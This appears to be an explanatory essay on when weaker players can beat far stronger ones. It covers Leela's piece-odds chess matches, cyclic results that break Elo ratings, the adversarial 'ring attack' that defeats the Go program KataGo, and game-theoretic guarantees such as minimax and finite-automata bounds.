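Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that to prepare, Navara played through more than 250 of the engine's games by hand and worked out a solid way to develop his pieces. He set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. During the match he shortened his thinking time to give the engine a better chance.

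In December 2024 Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, took the same handicap and scored one win, seven draws and six losses. Between the two matches, the project replaced Leela's ordinary network with one trained for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate scores for the games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. Navara scored 4½ out of 6 in those games, and Liang scored 2 out of 10. On the logistic curve, those scores differ by about 430 rating points. With so few games, the real difference could be from about 100 to 750, and Navara's preparation may account for some of it.

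Stronger players did no better in 2025. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost a nine-game blitz match 8½–½ in January. Anthony Wirig had earlier played the engine Komodo with the same handicap, and Lejeune (2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*) had challenged him to win a single game. Wirig won none of his 169 games, which were played at very fast time limits.

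Nakamura played 16 games against LeelaKnightOdds at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. He won one, drew two and lost 13, scoring 12.5%. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025) quotes a post in which Kaufman says that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. He resigned some games early because he wasn't interested in a draw, and Kaufman thinks he might otherwise have scored 3 points instead of 2.

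### Why perfect replies are the wrong assumption

More computing power usually makes an engine stronger, but it can make Leela weaker against people when Leela starts without a piece. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that a deeper search rates every move as losing. The engine then chooses the move that would last longest against an opponent like Stockfish, even if a human can answer it easily. The project therefore limited Leela's search to 20,000 positions per move when it started without a knight and 800 when it started without a queen.

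Suppose an engine that is a knight down can play a quiet move or a sharp one. After the quiet move, the best reply is obvious and the engine loses slowly against perfect play, but the human makes enough later mistakes for the engine to score 10% on average. After the sharp move, the best reply wins quickly for the human, but it is hard to see and the human misses it half the time. When that happens, the engine scores 80%, so the sharp move gives it an expected score of at least 40%. An engine that assumes perfect replies still plays the quiet move, because it delays defeat.

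If the handicap is large enough to give the human a forced win, every move available to the engine loses against perfect play, so the engine has to choose on other grounds, such as how likely this opponent is to make a mistake. The opponent's likely mistakes matter less to that choice in a normal game against an amateur, because a strong engine can play sound moves and wait for mistakes.

The first improvement was a setting called contempt, which makes Leela assume that it is much stronger than its opponent. Volunteers then trained special networks. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a Leela network and one that imitates people. The two never swap sides, according to Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games. The new network therefore learns how to play well with a piece missing and which moves a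 human opponent is likely to overlook.

In late February 2025, Leela's search gained a feature called "search contempt". Normally, the longer Leela searches a position, the more its predictions of the opponent's replies shift towards the best ones. Search contempt freezes those predictions early, so the simulated opponent remains as fallible as at the start. Freezing them too early can make Leela blunder, so later versions spend part of the search on ordinary analysis. Mcgowan says the search still eventually finds the replies that defeat Leela's tricks, and Leela then stops playing for them.

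Uri Blass, who helped organise the later match in Jerusalem, objected that a correct search would estimate the probability of each reply and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for these games. He also suggested that engines like Stockfish might be even better at handicap play if they had suitable networks, but nobody had trained any.

The right amount of search also depends on the opponent. In tests against engines that imitate grandmasters playing fast games, searching 15,000 positions per move worked best. People were apparently harder to trick than the imitations. Results improved after the project raised its search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions in January 2025, though Kaufman didn't know why.

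Leela does the opposite of what titotal and Navara did. It avoids exchanges that simplify the position, except when it can trade a piece for a more active one, and it often gives up more pawns for space or time. It also uses its pawns to shut in the opponent's remaining pieces. Sadler thinks creating and maintaining tension matters much more in these games than finding the best moves.

Some of this would work against any opponent. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges. In the project's tests, its handicap engines did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman believes they would also do better against traditional engines, but by a smaller margin.

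Titotal's results depend on his opponent's design as well as its strength. He faced an engine that is nearly unbeatable in normal chess but tries to prolong the game when it is losing. An engine can become much better at handicap play without becoming any better at ordinary chess, so the two players' ratings aren't enough to predict how much a handicap will offset a skill gap.

### Rooks, queens and pairs of knights

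In mid-2025 Nakamura played 14 blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook. He won two, drew five and lost seven, although he moved first in eight of them. His 32% score was about 210 rating points better than his result with an extra knight, a smaller improvement than he had expected. He also drew a match against Leela without its queen at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz and gives each player about a minute for the whole game.

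In the Jerusalem match of November 2025, the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Organisers paid prize money for wins and draws. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating in those games was 2321, with a 95% range of roughly 2220 to 2460.

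The Leela Chess Zero project also reports how accurately the human players moved, as judged by Stockfish. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Players mostly lost by missing complicated tactics that a master could usually see with enough time, rather than by making obvious blunders. In a typical loss, Leela slowly reduced its disadvantage until one serious human error made the game close, and then won after the human made further small errors. The five human winners simplified into winning endgames.

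In the March 2026 challenge, Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight. The Leela project offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games. At 3 minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers added one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games by strong players at the slower speed.

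Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating over 2700, had a winning score, 20–14. The next best result was 25–32, by Felix Xie, an international master (the title below grandmaster). Nobody else scored much above 30%. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said that the many bullet games he had played earlier against Leela without its queen had helped him.

Players could draw fairly easily, since Leela generally allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind, but draws didn't help them win the prize. Their wins took more than 70 moves on average. Many failed to win endgames when they were still about a piece ahead. With so little time left, even one extra second per move helped a great deal.

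A second challenge began on 21 March 2026, with Leela playing without its two knights and each player having 3 minutes. The prize was for the first titled player to reach a winning score with at least ten wins. Kaufman predicted that winning it would probably take a player of Xiong's class. It is unclear whether anyone has claimed the prize.

A weak player can still beat Leela with a large enough handicap. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes beating the engine when it started without its bishops and knights. It took nine games, one of which ended in stalemate. Once only a few pieces remained, this player could check Leela's possible moves one by one.

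### How thinking time changes the handicap

The matches in which Leela did best were mostly very fast. Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that such games prove little because people overlook simple things at that speed. He asked for games with 30 minutes or an hour per player.

Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long matches for small prizes, and that cheating with an engine is harder to detect in slow games. He thought a strong grandmaster with 3 minutes plus 1 second per move plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with 30 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. He also accepted that people blunder more in fast games. When Leela starts without its queen, it usually needs a fairly obvious blunder from its opponent to win, while with smaller handicaps it more often outplays the opponent gradually.

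The rook games show how large the effect of time is.

| Time limit for the human | Average opponent rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The difference between these speeds is about 600 points with the handicap. Kaufman says the usual estimate for human play is around 500, so time seems to matter more with the handicap. But he compared different groups of people, and the extra 100 points are well within the uncertainty of the classical result.

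Longer games plausibly favor the player with the extra piece, who already has a winning position and needs time to find safe moves. Leela gains little from extra time and can even play worse with it. For anyone strong enough to win with a given handicap in slow games, there should be a time limit at which the two sides score evenly. For Nakamura with an extra knight, Kaufman guessed 10 minutes plus 5 seconds. Another forum member objected that Nakamura would have to play 338 points better at that limit than at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. Kaufman conceded that three times as much thinking time was worth only about 200 points, and then predicted only a close match.

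### Break-even ratings

Kaufman uses the Jerusalem results to estimate the rating a person needs to score 50% against Leela in classical chess.

| Missing pieces | Kaufman's break-even rating | Games at long time limits behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | About 2600 | 8 against Joel Benjamin, 2 in Jerusalem |
| Rook | About 2400 | 31 in Jerusalem |
| Two knights | About 2000, for adults | 5 in Jerusalem |

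The estimate for the rook, 2400, is higher than the performance rating of 2321. Kaufman thinks the field was underrated, because 12 of its 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old. He also points out that Leela's performance rating was 2417 in its 17 games against titled players. Both performance ratings are consistent with 2400, but also with almost any rating between 2250 and 2450.

The knight estimate is less certain. In January 2025, Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight games against Leela with an extra knight, at 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. That puts the break-even rating at about 2430. Leela improved considerably with the new search a month later, so 2600 is plausible for the current version. The only evidence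 for it from slow games since then is Leela's two wins in Jerusalem, one against an international master and one against a player rated 2081.

With two knights missing, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one. Its performance rating was only 1743, but three games were against children aged 12 or 13 who were probably much stronger than their ratings. One draw was also due to a computer crash in a position the human would have struggled to hold. Kaufman's figure of 2000 allows for both problems and is partly a guess.

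That rating is still far above the roughly 1100 of titotal, who broke even against Stockfish when it was missing two bishops. By Kaufman's values, two bishops are worth one point more than two knights, and each result comes from at most five games. Even so, the 900-point rating difference suggests that an engine designed for handicap play is a far harder opponent for an amateur than Stockfish was for titotal.

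The break-even rating also depends on the time limit and the starting position. Kaufman adds about 100 points if the human has 45 minutes instead of 90, and another 100 if the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions, so that players can't rely on familiar openings.

### Who plays these games

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares win rates across ratings, handicaps and time limits on Lichess. Most of the million games are casual ones against people who chose to play, which biases the results, and the post's author thinks the win rates make the engine Leela look too strong. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing find the challenge interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's speed and play faster than they need to. A commenter adds that people resign more readily because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts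 a rematch. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

One user also distorted the data by playing over a thousand games against Leela with its queen and both rooks missing, which produced a visible spike in the results for one rating group.

Practice can also change the result. Another commenter, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, lost his first few games against Leela playing without its queen, but continued for about 70 games until his score passed 50%. Navara and Xiong also did better than most after studying or practising against the engine. Leela doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a person who learns how it plays gains an advantage that results from casual play don't measure.

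The main reports come from the project itself, and Kaufman both chooses the engine's settings and calculates its performance ratings. He left three losses on time, caused by crashes or restarts, out of his count of LeelaKnightOdds's results in early 2025. That is reasonable for measuring how well Leela plays, but a count of how often people win would include them. The games are public on Lichess, so others can check the results, as Blass did for some of the knight games. The matches with named grandmasters and the Jerusalem event are better evidence than the casual games, but they include few games.

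### A knight is worth more to a stronger player

The number of rating points a handicap is worth varies. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates how much stronger a player must be to give up a knight and still have an even game. The last column gives the weaker player's expected score in a game without the handicap, based on the logistic curve.

| Player who receives the knight | Rating gap that makes the game even | Expected score without the knight |
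|---|---|---|
| International master (about 2400) | About 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1800 | 600 | 3.1% |
| 1400 | 400 | 9.1% |
| 1100 | 300 | 15% |
| 900 | 200 | 24% |
| Average eight-year-old player | About 50 | 43% |

The figure for 1800 players comes from Kaufman's many games against his students, while those below it are rougher guesses. He thinks an extra piece helps weaker players less because they lose pieces by accident more often. A master can keep an extra knight for 40 moves and use it to win, but a beginner will probably give it back, and the opponent may then lose a piece too. This is also why titotal, as a child, often lost to his father even with an extra queen.

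The Jerusalem results don't clearly fit this pattern. If weaker players get less out of an extra rook, Leela's performance rating should be higher against them. It was 2417 against the titled players but, by the same calculation, only about 2200 against the others. Kaufman attributes this to draws. He says Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to break even, so it allows early repetitions, which weaker players accept and stronger ones avoid. Underrated juniors probably contributed too. Leela played only 14 games against the weaker group, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

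Handicap results also help compare human and engine ratings. If a 2600-rated player would break even against Leela with an extra knight in classical chess, and the knight is worth about 1,000 points at that level, Leela's strength on the human scale is about 3600, close to Stockfish 14's 3550 on the engine list. This agreement isn't independent evidence if Kaufman used engine ratings to estimate the 1,000 points.

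The same method gives Leela a much higher rating in blitz. Players rated about 2700 scored 4% with an extra knight, which corresponds to a gap of about 550 points. Adding 1,000 points for the knight puts Leela's rating at roughly 4250. On the logistic curve, a player rated 2700 would then draw about one normal blitz game in 3,800 and win none. Similarly, Kaufman is fairly sure that the knight-handicap version of Leela would beat any human in every normal game, though it might allow a draw over many thousands of games.

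The choice between these two estimates of the engine's rating changes titotal's expected score more than any correction to his own rating would. In a normal game, his calculated expected score is about 1 in 1.8 million against an engine rated 3600 and about 1 in 75 million against one rated 4250.

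## When a weaker player reliably beats a stronger one

Elo's formula uses one number per player, so it can't describe someone who loses to almost everybody but reliably beats one strong opponent. One example is a Go program that researchers built in 2022, which loses to beginners but won most of its games against the strongest Go engine available to the public.

### One rating is not enough for rock-paper-scissors

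Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three have the same rating. The formula therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, when the true chance is always 0% or 100%. Playing more games wouldn't correct the predictions, because the ratings already match each player's total score.

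Game theorists call results like these cyclic. Most real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). The first step in separating the two parts is to convert each expected score into the rating gap it implies. Suppose A scores against B like a player 200 points stronger, B does the same against C, but A scores against C like a player only 100 points stronger. The formula in *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) then sets each player's rating to the average of their gaps, including a gap of zero to themselves. A's rating is (0 + 200 + 100) / 3 = 100, B's is 0 and C's is −100.

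| Pairing | Gap implied by results | Gap between the ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| B against C | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| C against A | −100 | −200 | 100 |

The last column is a mild version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each player has an extra 100 points against the next. Every table of results splits this way, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that the split is unique.

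Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if it has no cyclic part. They also extended the system to include cycles. In the smallest version, each player has a rating r and two more numbers, x and y, and the logarithm of player i's odds against player j is

rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

You can describe rock, paper and scissors by treating x and y as coordinates and spacing three equally rated players evenly around a circle centred on the origin. The term in brackets then gives each player the same advantage over the next player around the circle. More complicated games may need several pairs of coordinates.

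The extra numbers have to come from recorded results, so a rating with any number of dimensions will miss a weakness that no opponent has ever exploited.

### Gaps that don't add up

Rating gaps can fail to add up even when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose the first player beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The first player is the strongest and the third the weakest, but the second has the highest total score because of the wins against the third. The best-fitting Elo ratings therefore put the second player about 77 points above the first, and predict that the first will win only 39% of the games between them.

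Bertrand and colleagues' solution gives each player a strength u and a consistency v. When the game is transitive, the logarithm of i's odds against j is

vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This could change the odds a lot when the skill gap is large. Nobody has measured the consistency scores of titotal and Stockfish, but if the two scores multiplied to 0.8, the gap between the players would count as 1,959 points, and titotal's chance would be about 17 times the calculated one.

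The method builds on the disc game, which Balduzzi and a different group of co-authors named in 2019 and which uses only the bracketed term from the formula with x and y. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, and that any table of results can be broken down into disc games, at most one of which is transitive. On tables from a range of games, their method predicted hidden results better on average than both Elo and the 2018 extension.

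They also applied it to 4.7 million online chess games in which a player rated at least 2400 met one rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive. Results in the video game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 meetings. The chess result is decent evidence that strong chess players rarely form cycles. But people who play each other that often are probably fairly close in strength, so it is much weaker evidence about amateurs and engines.

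### Where cycles are common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at middling skill. They picture a game's strategies stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how many beat each other in circles. The stack is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, then widens in the middle and narrows again towards perfect play.

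Part of the argument is a proof based on signalling. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to any table of results, including a cyclic one. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. People are unlikely to play like this, and the proof shows only that enormous cycles exist somewhere among fairly weak strategies.

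Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, to see where cycles occur in practice. The programs searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. For each game, the researchers found a mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average. They made the programs in that mixture the top group, then repeated the process with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors would all belong to one group. In the real games, the groups were largest at middling strength. The exception was Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly divide troops among several battlefields. Its groups kept growing as play improved.

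People seem to follow a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) reports that, in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), cycles were strongest in the middle of the rating range.

These findings suggest that ratings should be most trustworthy for very strong players. But each study either used whatever players were available or sampled programs of varying strength. None searched for the opponent that would do best against a particular strong player.

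### How a beginner-level program beat KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learned mostly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best reply. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because an untrained program would have lost almost every game to the finished version.

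The first attacker exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a weak professional. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost every game.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own. The attacker then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. They call this the cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones, but "ring attack" is less easily confused with cyclic results. KataGo typically predicts victory with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.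 Someone who had played Go for a few months could probably have saved the ring.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Ring attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but searching 10 million positions per move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers returned KataGo to five points where it had made the losing mistake and let it search a billion positions at each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

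The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public, the Go server KGS ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. GnuGo, an older program, is stronger, at 10 or 11 kyu. In ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, GnuGo is about 2,100 points below a version of AlphaZero that was probably weaker than KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The ladder method therefore puts the attacker more than 2,100 points below KataGo, which is not much smaller than the gap between titotal and Stockfish. At that gap, the logistic curve gives the weaker side less than a 1 in 177,000 chance of winning, but the attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo.

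Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then playing on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat virtually any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against several strong Go programs.

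Wang and colleagues point out that Czarnecki's spinning top suggests results among players as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. The two findings are compatible, because a player can be near the top in ordinary games and still lose to a weak opponent that nobody would normally meet. A rating estimates how a player does against the usual opponents, so it doesn't reliably predict results against someone who has trained to beat that player.

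### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

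In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network might learn to judge groups of stones in a way that works locally but fails for large rings.

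| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
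| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. All the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. A defender that had learned to stop one variation often lost to the next, even though people hardly notice the differences between them.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender won most of its games against each earlier attacker in the series. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. However, the attacker had the advantage that it could train last, against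 a defender that no longer changed.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions are still vulnerable.

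### A million practice games

This case is weaker evidence about a single conflict than it would seem from the 97% win rate. The ring attacker played about a million training games against an opponent that never adapted, and it could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had found the weakness before. A beginner who played KataGo once, without preparation, would almost certainly have lost.

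Practice against one opponent can also help against others. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. It won roughly 5% of its games against these unfamiliar opponents, thousands of times more than would be expected from a rating gap of this size. Pelrine's games also show that once someone has found a weakness, another player can study game records to learn how to exploit it.

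I think the objection holds when the weaker side has nothing similar to its opponent to practise on, but it is much less convincing when a copy, an earlier version or something closely related is available. The stronger side may also learn from its defeats. A small amount of training stopped the original attack, so an opponent that adapted quickly might lose to a particular trick only a few times.

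### Stockfish's blind spots

A strong player can have an obvious weakness that hardly affects its results. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but can't break through. In its example, White can move his rooks around forever while Black safely moves his king, so a person quickly sees that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the rules allow a draw, after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better.

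Stockfish still has this weakness for reasons similar to those behind KataGo's. A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare in those games, and recognising them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would not be very hard to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without the flaw.

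According to the post, Stockfish should still crush any human, with odds of 100 to 1 against Carlsen at his peak. Those odds are estimated from a rating gap of just over 800 points, not from games between them. The post adds that the one point Carlsen would score for every 100 of Stockfish's would almost certainly come from two draws.

The two weaknesses differ in how easily an opponent can bring them about. The ring attacker could set up its trap in almost every game, even while losing badly elsewhere on the board. To use a fortress, an amateur has to reach one against Stockfish before losing too much material, and the post gives no example of anyone doing so from the normal starting position. If titotal managed it once in 10,000 games and held the draw, his expected score would be at least 1 in 20,000, about 65 times the calculated figure, but his chance of winning would be no higher.

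## What game theory guarantees a less capable player

The ring attacker needed about a million practice games to learn how to beat KataGo. In some games, a weak player can keep a far stronger one from gaining an advantage without preparation, because a simple strategy guarantees the same result against every opponent. Game theorists have worked out when such strategies exist and, for some repeated games, how much more memory the stronger side needs before the guarantee fails.

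### A coin toss that nobody can outwit

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's choice. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the player who wants a match tosses the coin instead of choosing. If the opponent picks heads with probability q, the coin-tosser wins with probability

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

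The q cancels out, so it doesn't matter how the opponent chose it. A child and a supercomputer both win half their rounds on average against a fair coin that they can't see. The other player can get the same guarantee by flipping a fair coin too, so the value of the game is one half for each side.

Ratings can't describe a player who chooses by tossing a coin. Suppose a gifted predictor wins 90% of rounds against people who choose by instinct, which corresponds to a rating gap of 382 points. The coin-tosser scores 50% against everyone, and so appears level with both the predictor and the instinctive players.

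In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a guarantee of this kind, provided that the players may choose at random. If x is one player's strategy, y is the opponent's, and r(x, y) is the first player's average result, the minimax theorem is

max over x of min over y of r(x, y) = min over y of max over x of r(x, y)

When players can randomize their choices, the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent equals the lowest result to which an opponent can hold that player. This result is called the value of the game. Without randomness, the two can differ. In matching pennies, for example, a player's guarantee falls from ½ to 0 if the opponent can foresee every choice.

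The value can differ from one half. If one player hides a coin in one of ten boxes and the other gets one guess, guessing at random succeeds one time in ten against any hider, and no other method guarantees more.

### A guarantee that nobody can use

Chess players see the whole board, so they don't need randomness for a guarantee. Exactly one of three things is true of chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw. This theorem is usually credited to a 1913 paper by Zermelo.

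The usual modern proof works backwards from the end of the game. We label every final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. We then go back one move at a time, giving each position the best label the player to move can reach. Because the rules don't let a game continue forever, the labels eventually reach the starting position, and its label is the value of chess.

If chess is a draw under perfect play, as most experts believe, then there is a strategy titotal could follow and never lose to Stockfish. His expected score would be at least one half, rather than 1 in 1.3 million. But chess has more than 10^40 positions, and nobody has labelled enough of them as wins, draws or losses to write that strategy down.

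Mathematicians have proved that the player who moves first in Hex has a winning strategy on a board of any size. If the second player had one instead, the first player could place a token anywhere and then follow that same strategy. An extra token never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show what the winning moves are, and on a large board a beginner who goes first still loses to an expert.

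### How far a player falls short

The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's result against the opponent best able to beat it. In matching pennies, choosing by a fair coin flip has an exploitability of zero. Someone who switches between heads and tails 60% of the time will win only 40% of rounds against an opponent who notices, so their exploitability is 10 percentage points.

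An opponent's skill can never lower a player's average result by more than this shortfall. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the drawing moves has no shortfall, so the opponent's skill doesn't matter. But playing safe can also limit how much a player gains from a weak opponent, since the coin-tosser wins only half the rounds even against a beginner.

A player with a very high rating can still be very exploitable. A perfect Go player would score at least half against any opponent over equal numbers of games with each colour. KataGo scored under 3% against the ring attacker, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

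In 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling at the University of Alberta published a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even against a perfect opponent, the strategy loses on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The team called the game "essentially solved" because such an opponent couldn't be confident of finishing ahead even after a lifetime of play. The strategy covers more than ten trillion situations, far too many for anyone to memorise, but a poor player who could look up each decision would have the same protection against any opponent.

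### Machines of unequal size

Few players can look up a perfect strategy, and every real player has limits. In the early 1950s, engineers were playing noughts and crosses on an early computer called SEAC. Neyman recalls in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would make of a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs limit them. Hoffman's question led Neyman to pose a problem that his student Elchanan Ben-Porath solved.

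The problem uses finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Before play starts, each side picks a machine, possibly at random, with no more states than its limit allows. The two machines then play the same small game forever, with no further random choices. The result is the average payoff over the long run.

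The smallest example is matching pennies between a one-state machine and a two-state machine. A one-state machine can only play heads forever or tails forever. Its owner can toss a coin to decide which, but this protects it for only one round. The two-state machine, which wins when the pennies match, plays heads until it loses and then plays tails forever, so it wins every round except possibly the first.

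With larger machines, doubling the size is nowhere near enough. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considers any zero-sum game in which one side's machine has n states and the other's has Q(n), which is at least n. If

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows

then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. The larger machine may have n² states, or n¹⁰⁰, and its advantage still vanishes in the limit.

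The smaller side's defence is simple. In matching pennies, its owner tosses a coin n times, builds a machine that plays those n results in order, and lets it repeat them forever. Each time the list restarts, the larger machine is in one of its m states. From any given state, it will match about half of the list, give or take some luck. At best, the larger machine always happens to be in the luckiest of its m states. A standard bound on the luckiest of m tries limits its long-run win rate to

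½ + √(ln m / 2n)

| States of the smaller machine | States of the larger machine | Larger machine wins at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 58.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 53.0% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 50.4% |

These limits are very different from the scaling laws for board games. In Jones's random-number model, a player with a thousandth of its opponent's computing power wins one game in 1,001, whereas a machine with a thousandth of its opponent's states wins at least 41.7% of its rounds in the first row of this table.

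### When the larger machine takes everything

Once a list of n tosses starts to repeat, an opponent that can store the whole list will win every round. For a list of ten tosses, the opponent needs 1,023 states to track the tosses so far, one for each possible record, and then ten states for each of the 1,024 possible lists to replay it. With these 11,263 states, the opponent loses at most ten rounds and wins the rest.

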